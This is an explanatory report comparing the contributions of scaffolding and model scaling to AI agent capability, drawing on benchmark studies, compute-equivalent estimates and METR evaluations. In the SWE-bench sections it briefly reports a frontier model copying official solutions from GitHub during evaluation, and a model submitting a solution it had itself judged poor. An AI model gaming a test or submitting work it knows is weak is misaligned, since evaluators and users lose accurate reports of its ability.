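# Scaffolding versus scaling: how much of AI capability comes from the systems built around models

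## Models, scaffolds and the two claims in dispute

AI agents are computer systems that carry out work in many steps, such as repairing a program or resolving an insurance denial, with little human direction. Most current agents combine a language model, which is a neural network trained to generate text, with ordinary software that connects the model to files, programs and websites. Both parts have improved quickly, and researchers disagree about how much of the progress comes from each. The answer would help predict where further gains will come from. It also matters for safety, because engineers can read and edit the software line by line but cannot yet do the same inside a neural network.

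### What each part does

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (integers that stand for words or pieces of words) and generates more tokens, one at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed during use. The model is only this trained network. It keeps no memory between calls, and, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* points out, without tools it can only respond with text.

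A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, control flow and checks. Much of the technical literature calls it a "harness". AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, draws the boundary at the model's internals, so code that calls the model is normally scaffolding, while fine-tuning, which changes the weights, is not. An agent is a model together with its scaffold, acting in repeated steps towards a goal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also describes an agent as this pair and divides the scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting observations, managing the context, running the control loop, executing actions, storing state, and verifying and governing what happens.

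Scaffolds vary widely in size. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared several that programmers use daily. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, a command line. Anthropic's Claude Code adds dedicated tools for searching and editing files, a long set of standing instructions, and automatic summaries of long sessions.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a test of some date-handling code fails, and a programmer types "fix the failing tests". The scaffold first assembles a prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt contains general instructions, a machine-readable list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, and the current directory, followed by the programmer's request (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

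The model responds to this prompt with either a final message or a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, in this case the shell and the command that runs the tests. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, adds the output (say, an error on line 40 of some file) to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. In its next few responses, the model might ask to search for the relevant file, read it, edit it and rerun the tests. Anthropic lists similar steps for the same request.

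A scaffold needs a rule for ending the loop. Codex stops when the model generates a message with no tool call. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), mini-swe-agent stops when a command's output begins with a completion marker, or when the run reaches a limit on cost or steps. If a command takes too long, the scaffold adds an error message to the conversation and continues the run. These rules directly affect scores, because an agent that reaches its step limit one call before making the edit fails the task, even if that edit would have been correct.

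The prompt grows with every pass, but each model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When the history passes a certain length, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version so that the agent can continue. Compaction loses some detail, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a session may disappear. mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, so a run ends when its history outgrows the window.

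*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, reduces the scaffold's loop to three procedures: a context builder C, an executor U and a stopping rule T. Let s be the current state of the task, including files, history and remaining budget. C turns the state into a prompt, c = C(s). The model π gives a probability distribution over responses, from which one response a is drawn: a ~ π(· | c). U carries out a, collects the result and updates the state, and T determines whether to repeat the loop. The model effect is the change in score when the model changes and the tasks, C, U and T stay the same. The scaffold effect is the change in score when C, U or T changes and the tasks and π stay the same.

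### Which side of the line scaling falls on

Scaling means improving a model by using more computation to train it. Part of that computation goes into pre-training, which adjusts the network's weights to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers scale pre-training by using a larger network, more text, or both. A growing part goes into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Both kinds of training change the weights, so their effects are part of the model.

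Developers also use more computation when a model runs, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as widespread. This is usually called inference-time scaling, although it does not change the model's weights, and it does not fit neatly under either scaling or scaffolding. A model learns in training to generate a long chain of reasoning before its answer, and a setting controls only how much it reasons. A fair comparison of scaffolds has to keep that setting constant, as Liu and Han did by choosing high reasoning effort in every scaffold wherever the model offered the option.

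Repeated attempts are different because the scaffold organises them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the bugs in a single attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five attempts. A user benefits from the extra attempts only if the scaffold can identify one that worked, which it often can, at least roughly. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They used separate evaluation data to pick the best rule-abiding result of three attempts, and this reliably gave a better program than a single attempt.

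Reinforcement learning makes the credit harder to divide, because a model alone cannot act and so has to be trained as an agent inside some scaffold. The weights then pick up habits that suit that scaffold. In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model inside a scaffold named ZeroClaw and tested it on everyday office tasks. Its score there rose by 13.5 points, from 32.5% to 46.0%. In OpenClaw and Codex, two scaffolds absent from its training, the same weights gained only 3.3 and 4.6 points. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three ways a model can become tied to a scaffold: by depending on its format for tool calls, its way of laying out the history, or its built-in cues for when to reflect and when to stop.

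Developers now train models across many scaffolds to counter this. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes small, recombinable scaffolds built for this. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) defined 243 combinations of scaffold components, trained on 18, and tested on 18 others and on Claude Code. Their smaller model averaged 39.0% after training in varied scaffolds and 29.8% after training in one. With a different learning algorithm, the advantage shrank to 3 points, so the size of the benefit is still very uncertain.

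By the definitions above, all of these gains belong to the model because they are in the weights, but part of the gain appears only with the right scaffold. The line between model and scaffold also moves over time. Guo and colleagues describe planning, tool use and checking as behaviours that developers increasingly train into the weights, so a feature that a scaffold supplies one year may later be part of the model.

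### The two claims

The scaffolding claim is that the engineering around scaled models makes them both useful and safe. In the bug-fixing loop, running the tests again raises the chance of a correct repair and also catches bad ones. Permission rules, logs and the ability to undo an edit protect the programmer, and a company would want them anyway before handing real work to an agent. According to AISafety.info, reasoning done through a scaffold typically takes place in text or code that people can inspect, while reasoning inside the network runs through huge arrays of numbers that they cannot yet interpret. The site also reports that the company Conjecture pursued scaffolded systems partly because it thought them safer than simply scaling language models. If these arguments are right, commercial and safety incentives largely align.

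The world-model claim holds that a different architecture would provide control and capability together. A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. A planner could use one to compare the predicted results of possible actions and choose the course with the lowest cost. Designers could then add a guardrail cost, a penalty that should rule out harmful actions whatever the task, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposes in the best-known design of this kind. The world model would have to be causal, meaning that its predictions stay correct when someone intervenes. For example, if doctors give a certain drug to the sickest patients, hospital records may show that patients who receive it die more often. A system that has learned only this correlation will wrongly predict what happens if everyone receives the drug. The argument is that, with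 a sound causal model, better prediction would improve both the agent's work and its avoidance of harm.

How much credit goes to the model and how much to the scaffold matters most directly to the scaffolding claim. If a strong model does nearly as well in a simple scaffold as in an elaborate one, people can get most of the capability without the protective engineering.

### A two-by-two example

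Take a weak and a strong model, a plain and a rich scaffold, and 100 tasks. The scores here are invented.

| | Plain scaffold | Rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 50 |
| Strong model | 60 | 70 |

The scaffold effect is 30 points with the weak model and 10 with the strong one, an average of 20. The model effect is 40 points in the plain scaffold and 20 in the rich one, an average of 30. The interaction is how much the scaffold effect depends on the model, which is 10 − 30 = −20. Comparing the model effect across scaffolds gives the same result, 20 − 40 = −20. The strong model may already do some of what the rich scaffold supplies. It also had less room to improve, with 40 tasks unsolved in the plain scaffold against the weak model's 80. The four scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

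The 50-point gain from 20 to 70 can be correctly divided between the model and the scaffold in two ways, depending on which is upgraded first. If an engineer upgrades the model first, it adds 40 points and the scaffold adds 10, but if the scaffold is upgraded first, it adds 30 and the model adds 20.

Averaging over the grid removes the dependence on order. Wang and colleagues write each score as

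y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

where μ is the overall mean, α the model's average deviation from it, β the scaffold's, γ what remains for the particular pairing, and ε the variation between repeated runs. In the invented grid μ is 50, α is ±15, β is ±10 and γ is ±5. Squaring each component and adding over the four cells gives 900 for the model, 400 for the scaffold and 100 for the interaction, or 64%, 29% and 7% of the total.

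Those percentages describe this grid, not models and scaffolds in general. The next table keeps the strong model's score in the rich scaffold at 70 throughout and changes what it is compared with.

| What the experimenter compares | Scores | Model share | Scaffold share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong model, plain and rich scaffold | 20, 50 / 60, 70 | 64% | 29% | 7% |
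| Two similar strong models, plain and rich scaffold | 58, 66 / 60, 70 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Weak and strong model, two similar rich scaffolds | 50, 52 / 70, 71 | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

Published results differ in this way. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models chosen because they were close together on a leaderboard, with three scaffolds ranging from one with no retries or checks to one with self-checking and rollback. The variance in scores across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, from small to frontier, each in a common scaffold and in its maker's own. The range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. I see no conflict between these results, because the first study compared models of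 similar ability and the second compared models of widely different ability.

The two results are compatible because the experimenters compared different things. Wang and colleagues tested five mid-sized models in five scaffolds and put the scaffold's share at about a quarter, including the interaction between model and scaffold. Including the interaction would by itself raise the scaffold's share in the first invented grid from 29% to 36%.

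Even the interaction measured for a single pairing of model and scaffold depends on which other models are in the analysis. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven scaffolds. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.62 points higher in the Goose scaffold than expected from the averages. Removing another model from the analysis cut that figure to 1.92, although GLM-5.3-Flash's own scores had not changed.

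Real interactions between model and scaffold can be far larger than the one in the invented example. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two models, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, in two scaffolds, R2E-Gym and their own minimal nano-agent. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it inside R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Someone who tested only in R2E-Gym would conclude that the models were about equal, even though Devstral-2 solved about twice as many tasks in nano-agent.

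### Why a difference needs a rerun

The invented grids treat every score as exact, but real scores vary even when the same model and scaffold are rerun on the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times, and the gap between its best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in how the model picks tokens did not remove the variation. Two runs on the same bug usually diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and a small early difference can lead to an entirely different repair. A published gain of 2 or 3 points from one run of each system may therefore be due to chance.

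Liu and Han compared the effect of swapping the scaffold with that of rerunning the same one. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. An experiment with 45 tasks detects a true difference of about 12 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the same problem on their single flight-delay task, where comparisons based on three runs of each agent ranked the weaker pairing higher 28% to 44% of the time.

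Interactions are even harder to establish because they combine four noisy scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, the standard deviation is about 2.1 points for the difference between two scores and 3 points for the interaction. The 20-point interaction in the first invented grid is far larger than that noise. The interaction in the second grid is only 2 points. Ten runs in each of its four cells would reduce the uncertainty to about 1 point, which would barely be enough to establish the interaction.

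## A 2023 study that priced scaffolding in training compute

Benchmark scores alone do not show whether a better scaffold is worth as much as a bigger model, because gaining ten points on a math benchmark can take a very different amount of work from gaining ten points on a coding benchmark. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt to measure improvements in a common unit, training computation, or "compute". For each improvement, they estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same result.

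The 2023 study surveyed "post-training enhancements", its term for techniques that improve a model after its main training run. This category is wider than scaffolding because it also includes fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

### How the conversion works

Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a benchmark, and the same model with an enhancement scores p\*. Let C′ be the compute it would take to train a model that scores p\* without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is

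CEG = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much as training with five times the compute.

One of the study's examples comes from a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues on math word problems. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on 7,500 problems. In one condition, the model answered each test problem once. In the other, it wrote 100 candidate solutions, and a second copy, fine-tuned to judge whether a solution was correct, picked the best. With this verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) outscored one with 175 billion without a verifier. All the GPT-3 models had trained on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to size, and the larger model had used about 26 times as much (the smaller model's exact size was nearer 6.7 billion). Because the smaller model won, C′ must be more than 26 times C, and the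 gain is "greater than 26".

Training the verifier took little compute. It saw 7,500 × 100 solutions of about 200 tokens each, or 150 million tokens, which is 0.05% of the 300 billion that GPT-3 had trained on. Using it took about 200 times the compute of a single attempt, since the system had to write and rate 100 solutions for each answer.

Where no such pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one experiment, a verifier trained on feedback on every step of a solution scored 8 points higher than one trained only on final answers. Elsewhere in the same data, using 200 times as much compute added 20 points. Gaining 8 points from compute alone would therefore take 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute.

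### Five kinds of enhancement

The table gives one example of each kind. All the figures describe models from 2023 or earlier.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools | Over 20 on facts, math and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
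| Prompting | Chain of thought, which shows the model worked examples of step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on two math benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which searches through a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Solution selection | The verifier described above | Over 26 on math word problems | 0.05% | About 200 times |
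| Data generation | Minerva, a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on two easier benchmarks, over 67 on two harder ones | 10% | Unchanged |

Estimates for a single technique varied as much as estimates for different kinds of technique. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, giving a model a few solved examples helped as much as multiplying its training compute by more than 26, but on two other benchmarks the factor was only about 2. A system that looked up similar passages while predicting text gained a factor of 43 on one dataset and almost nothing on two others. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and preferences to follow instructions, gained a factor of more than 3,900 at that task and nothing on many standard language benchmarks.

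Scaffolding in the narrow sense has the thinnest evidence of the five. Its one figure in the summary table comes from a set of short Python problems, on which GPT-3.5 inside LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. GPT-4 had probably used about ten times as much training compute, but OpenAI had not published the compute figure for either model. On a question-answering benchmark, the straight-line method gave LATS a gain of about 400, but the line was fitted to only two points. The study has no estimate for agents that played Minecraft or ran chemistry experiments, because a bare language model could not attempt those tasks at any size, so there may be no C′ to use in the formula.

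Toolformer and Minerva improved through changes to their weights, so by the definitions used earlier, their gains belong to the model. The study is therefore better evidence that developers could improve a finished model with little extra compute than that scaffolds were the best way to do it.

The result is best known from the summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which says some enhancements gave gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute for less than 1% of the cost. The 1% covers only the one-time cost of fine-tuning, not researchers' time or the extra computation for each answer, which was very large for LATS and the verifier.

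### Why the estimates are rough

Davidson and colleagues took their scores from the papers that introduced each technique and ran no experiments of their own. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does well.

The formula also gives enormous values wherever extra training helps little. Suppose ten times the compute adds 15 points on one benchmark and 3 points on another, and a new prompt adds 15 points on both. By the straight-line method, the prompt is worth 10 times the compute on the first benchmark and 100,000 (10^5) times on the second. Something similar probably happened with Minerva. When it answered each problem many times and submitted the most common answer, the method valued its gain on a hard math benchmark at 1.2 million times the compute. Davidson and colleagues themselves thought some of these figures were implausibly high.

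A poorly trained comparison model also inflates the gain. The estimate for chain of thought used PaLM-540B, which Google had trained on too little data for its size. A better-trained model of that size would have scored higher, so the gain from the prompt would have looked smaller. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, the gains were much smaller.

The researchers also couldn't determine how gains combine. If two techniques each improve a model as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute would, using both might match a 100-fold increase, or little more than a 10-fold increase if they fix the same mistakes. The researchers suspected diminishing returns but had too few experiments to measure them.

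### From single techniques to a yearly forecast

Forecasters wanted to know how quickly models improve as people build better tools around them, because these gains can continue after a model's weights are released or stolen. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos attempted to estimate this rate in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment. They warned that their work involved a lot of guesswork, some of it not well justified.

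The researchers first converted each published gain to a value for an "average task". WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, had a gain of 20 on question answering. They multiplied this by two fifths to get 8, because WebGPT seemed much less useful for other work. For chain of thought, they chose 3, based on estimates of more than 9 from the original paper and about 1.5 from a later one.

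Next they combined the techniques within each kind, using subjective guesses about overlap. By late 2023 the running totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution selection, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these together would give about 860 million, which nobody believed, so they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and shrank each successive one:

total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

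They set M, the "composability constant", to 0.6 and called the choice arbitrary. With the 2023 totals, the formula then gives about 45,000. It gives about 1,200 if M is 0.3 and about 2.4 million if M is 0.8. They considered all three values of M defensible, so the result depends mostly on M, which no one had measured.

The yearly trend was less sensitive, but still very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues' central estimate was a factor of 10 a year, ranging from about 4 to about 40 as M varied. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously, and by the end of the project they had lost much of their confidence in the unit. They recommended experiments that add enhancements to a fixed model, and suggested that future forecasts mostly use raw performance.

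Later forecasts still used the estimate, but with little weight. Lifland (2025), in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, listed it among the evidence for an update to the timelines in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and added that it should be taken "very lightly". Overall, he estimated that better software of every kind was worth a factor of 6.3 a year, while training compute grew 4.5 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, software therefore accounts for log 6.3 / (log 6.3 + log 4.5), or 55% of the progress. This 55% includes better training algorithms, so it is not an estimate of the scaffold's share. With training compute growing 4.5 times a year, the 2023 study's headline gain of 5 to 20 times equals one to two years of that growth.

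### Why evaluators test with a good scaffold

If later enhancements can make a model more capable, a safety test of the model in a crude scaffold may miss dangerous capabilities. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound. They also proposed a safety buffer, so that protective measures would apply before a model reached the level evaluators considered dangerous.

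METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, measured how large such a buffer might need to be. It ran a series of agents on 195 tasks, including web research, programming and system administration. In a basic scaffold, the raw pre-trained GPT-4 completed 5% of tasks, and the version released in June 2023, which OpenAI had trained further, completed 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a separate model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's further training had raised the score by about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold.

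Two popular scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. Evidently, a poor scaffold hurt performance more easily than an elaborate one improved it. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4, so the 5% was probably too low.

METR addressed this in guidelines from the same period. Evaluators should use the highest-scoring scaffold available, read the failed runs and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them. If a bug cuts off the task instructions, they should fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, they should try to improve its performance on practice tasks but let failures in the final test stand. Some fixes help on one task and hurt on another. For example, telling an agent to check every step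 may use up its token budget. METR described these categories as reasoned guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

A weak scaffold can also distort a forecast. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Pimpale and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little effort to bring out its abilities and 62.2% with a lot. A trend line that moved from low-effort to high-effort results would show rapid progress even if the model had not changed.

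### Reasoning moves from the prompt into the weights

Chain of thought began in 2022 as a way of writing prompts. Users included a few worked solutions, and the model imitated their step-by-step style. Davidson and colleagues counted this technique as an enhancement, but OpenAI made it part of the model itself with o1, introduced in September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 on examples of written-out reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that led to good answers.

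Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's older models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times and centred on about 10. Reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

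A reasoning model also writes much more before it answers, so Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer output. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, and assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. They attributed the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking to the training, and the further gain from turning on extended thinking to the longer output. Each contributed about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would consist of two factors of about 3.2.

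The philosopher Toby Ord split the improvement differently using the same data. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so part of the improvement attributed to training came from longer output. Ord plotted the newer model's score against the logarithm of its output length and used the plot to estimate what it would have scored at the older model's length.

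| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition math) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (harder competition math) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's comparison is the fairer one, but its percentages depend on the order of the upgrades, as in the invented two-by-two grid. Ord counts the training first and the longer output second. The comparison doesn't include Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing up to 30 times as much without the training. If the model would have rambled and gained nothing, the 28 points on MATH come from the interaction between training and length, and can't be credited to either alone. Ord thinks the training taught the model to use long chains of reasoning productively. The practical difference is that a developer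 pays for training once, while longer output has to be paid for with every answer.

Developers soon put much more money into this kind of training. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a $20 million model with $2 million of post-training matched a conventional $200 million model. Ho and Denain expected a similar shift for systems of several cooperating agents. In August 2025 they argued that such systems relied on elaborate prompts and that this was unlikely to last, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

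The 2023 figures are a poor guide to what a scaffold can add now. Chain-of-thought prompting produced a measurable gain in GPT-3 and PaLM because they did not reason at length unless prompted to. A model that learned to do so in training already has much of that gain, so a forecaster who also applies the old factor of 9 counts that part twice.

### The same models in METR's and the vendors' scaffolds

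METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the tasks that an agent succeeds at half the time. METR used two general-purpose scaffolds for most of its measurements. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several copies propose actions and several more rate them. Critics suspected that these scaffolds held the models back. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the measurements, said there was a general consensus that OpenAI's models do better in Codex than elsewhere.

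METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this directly by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with its earlier runs in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with its earlier runs in Triframe, METR's own scaffold. To see whether the differences could be chance, the researcher recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, nearly an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was usually ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant.

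The vendors' extra engineering did not help, apparently because Codex and Claude Code are designed for a person to check in and correct the agent, while METR's tasks run without anyone present. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan and submitted it anyway.

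METR raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million in case it needed more tokens, but the horizon barely changed. The researcher thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, could plausibly do better in Codex than plain GPT-5, but doubted that it would more than double the horizon.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, even a scaffold that doubled every model's horizon would bring each forecast date forward only once, by a little over four months, and would leave the growth rate unchanged. Scaffolds could explain the trend itself only if their contribution doubled every 131 days, and METR's comparison of two late-2025 models gives no sign of that.

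The comparison could still have missed a moderate effect. METR estimated the horizon of another model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at between 75 and 350 minutes. The upper figure is 4.7 times the lower one, which is more than two doublings, or about 290 days of the trend. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, as a reply to the same critique pointed out. Two scaffolds tested on the same tasks share that uncertainty, so the difference between them is easier to measure than either horizon, but a gain of 20% or 30% could easily go unnoticed.

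Scaffolds may also help more on larger tasks. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in early 2026 at the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a custom scaffold that kept models working on two very large software projects. The models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work, and the scaffold mostly made up for their tendency to stop early. The author concluded that models perform well below their potential with basic scaffolds once a task would fill at least a third of the context window. But he attributed most of the gap between these results and METR's to the tasks, because an agent that can test its own software can keep correcting its mistakes.

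METR's suite cannot settle this for current models. By January 2026, METR was reporting that the suite had relatively few tasks the newest models could not complete, which leaves little room for a better scaffold to show an advantage. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

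## Repairing software: swapping the model against swapping the scaffold

METR's comparison covered only two models. Software repair offers more evidence, because researchers have tested dozens of models and scaffolds on the same public sets of bugs. Their results appear to conflict. In some studies, switching scaffolds changed a model's score by 10 to 50 points, while in others it made no more difference than rerunning the same scaffold.

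### SWE-bench and its successors

A SWE-bench task gives the agent a bug report or feature request from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a copy of the project from before its programmers resolved the issue. The agent edits the code, and the evaluator then runs tests that the agent has not seen. The edited code must pass the tests that failed until the programmers resolved the issue, as well as tests that passed all along.

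The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, all in Python. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks left after reviewers removed tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Verified Mini is a sample of 50 of those. SWE-bench Pro followed with 731 public tasks in several programming languages, many of which require changes to several files.

Agents can now solve nearly all the tasks in even the harder set. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, most often because the grading software was faulty or the tests required something the description never mentioned. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version. Scores of 50% or 70% from 2024 and 2025 are therefore out of date, but the differences between them still show how much a new model or scaffold added at the time.

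### Better models in the same scaffold

Guo and colleagues collected published SWE-bench Verified scores, which allow a rough comparison of successive Claude models in two scaffolds. One, SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and special tools for editing files. The other, mini-SWE-agent, is its much smaller descendant.

| Model | SWE-agent with tools | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% | – |
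| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.2% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 73.2% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 82.0% |

The score in SWE-agent rose by 24 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4, and the score in mini-SWE-agent also rose by 24 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. These results don't come from one controlled experiment, and the settings differ somewhat. For example, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended thinking turned on and 74.4% at a medium reasoning setting, but that 2.4-point difference is small compared with the 24-point gain.

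SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 7.5 with Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4. The better models also had fewer unsolved tasks left to gain, so the smaller lead doesn't by itself show that they had less use for the extra tools. As a share of the tasks each model failed in mini-SWE-agent, the lead fell much more gently, from 22% to 21% to 17%.

A more recent benchmark, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026), tested ten models in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Each model was given chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request builds on the code the agent left after the previous one. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39.2% of the chains, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7%.

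Cuadron and Gupta also added a repair step outside the model. When the hidden tests failed, the agent received a message that verification had failed and could attempt one repair. This raised average completion from 51% to 59%, with individual models gaining between 1 and 22 points. An ordinary scaffold could not send that message because it has no hidden tests to run, but a company with its own good test suite might get part of the benefit.

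### The case for disclosing the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing two models on long tasks requires knowing which scaffolds they ran in. They reason that a model receives only the text the scaffold puts in the prompt, so it cannot react to a failed command or a forgotten file unless the scaffold passes that information on. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but the scaffold still determines how soon the model receives information about them.

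One proposal is to publish every score with a "harness card" that lists the tools, time limits, memory rules and checks. Anyone comparing models should either run them all in one scaffold or run each in several and report how the ranking changes.

Public benchmark results show large differences when the same model runs in different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SEAL, a standard scaffold, and 55.4% in Claude Code. That gap is about twice the 4.9 points between the best and worst of the six leading models in SEAL. On Verified Mini, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, recorded a gap of nearly 48 points between two scaffolds for OpenAI's o4-mini. With a change of scaffold, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34%.

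A drop of 34 points is too large to be due to chance, even on 50 tasks. But the higher scores came from SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for repairing code, and the lower ones from a generalist scaffold. The gap therefore shows how much a poorly suited scaffold lowers scores more than how much improving a well-suited one would raise them.

The SWE-bench Pro comparison has another possible weakness. Dan and colleagues report that, on the original version of that benchmark, a frontier model with network access copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. A scaffold with web access could therefore score higher on the old version for reasons unrelated to programming.

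In the small experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested three similar models in three scaffolds, running each pairing twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Going from the simplest scaffold to the fullest raised GLM-5.1's score by 13.0 points, and those of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. Within each scaffold, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5.0 points apart.

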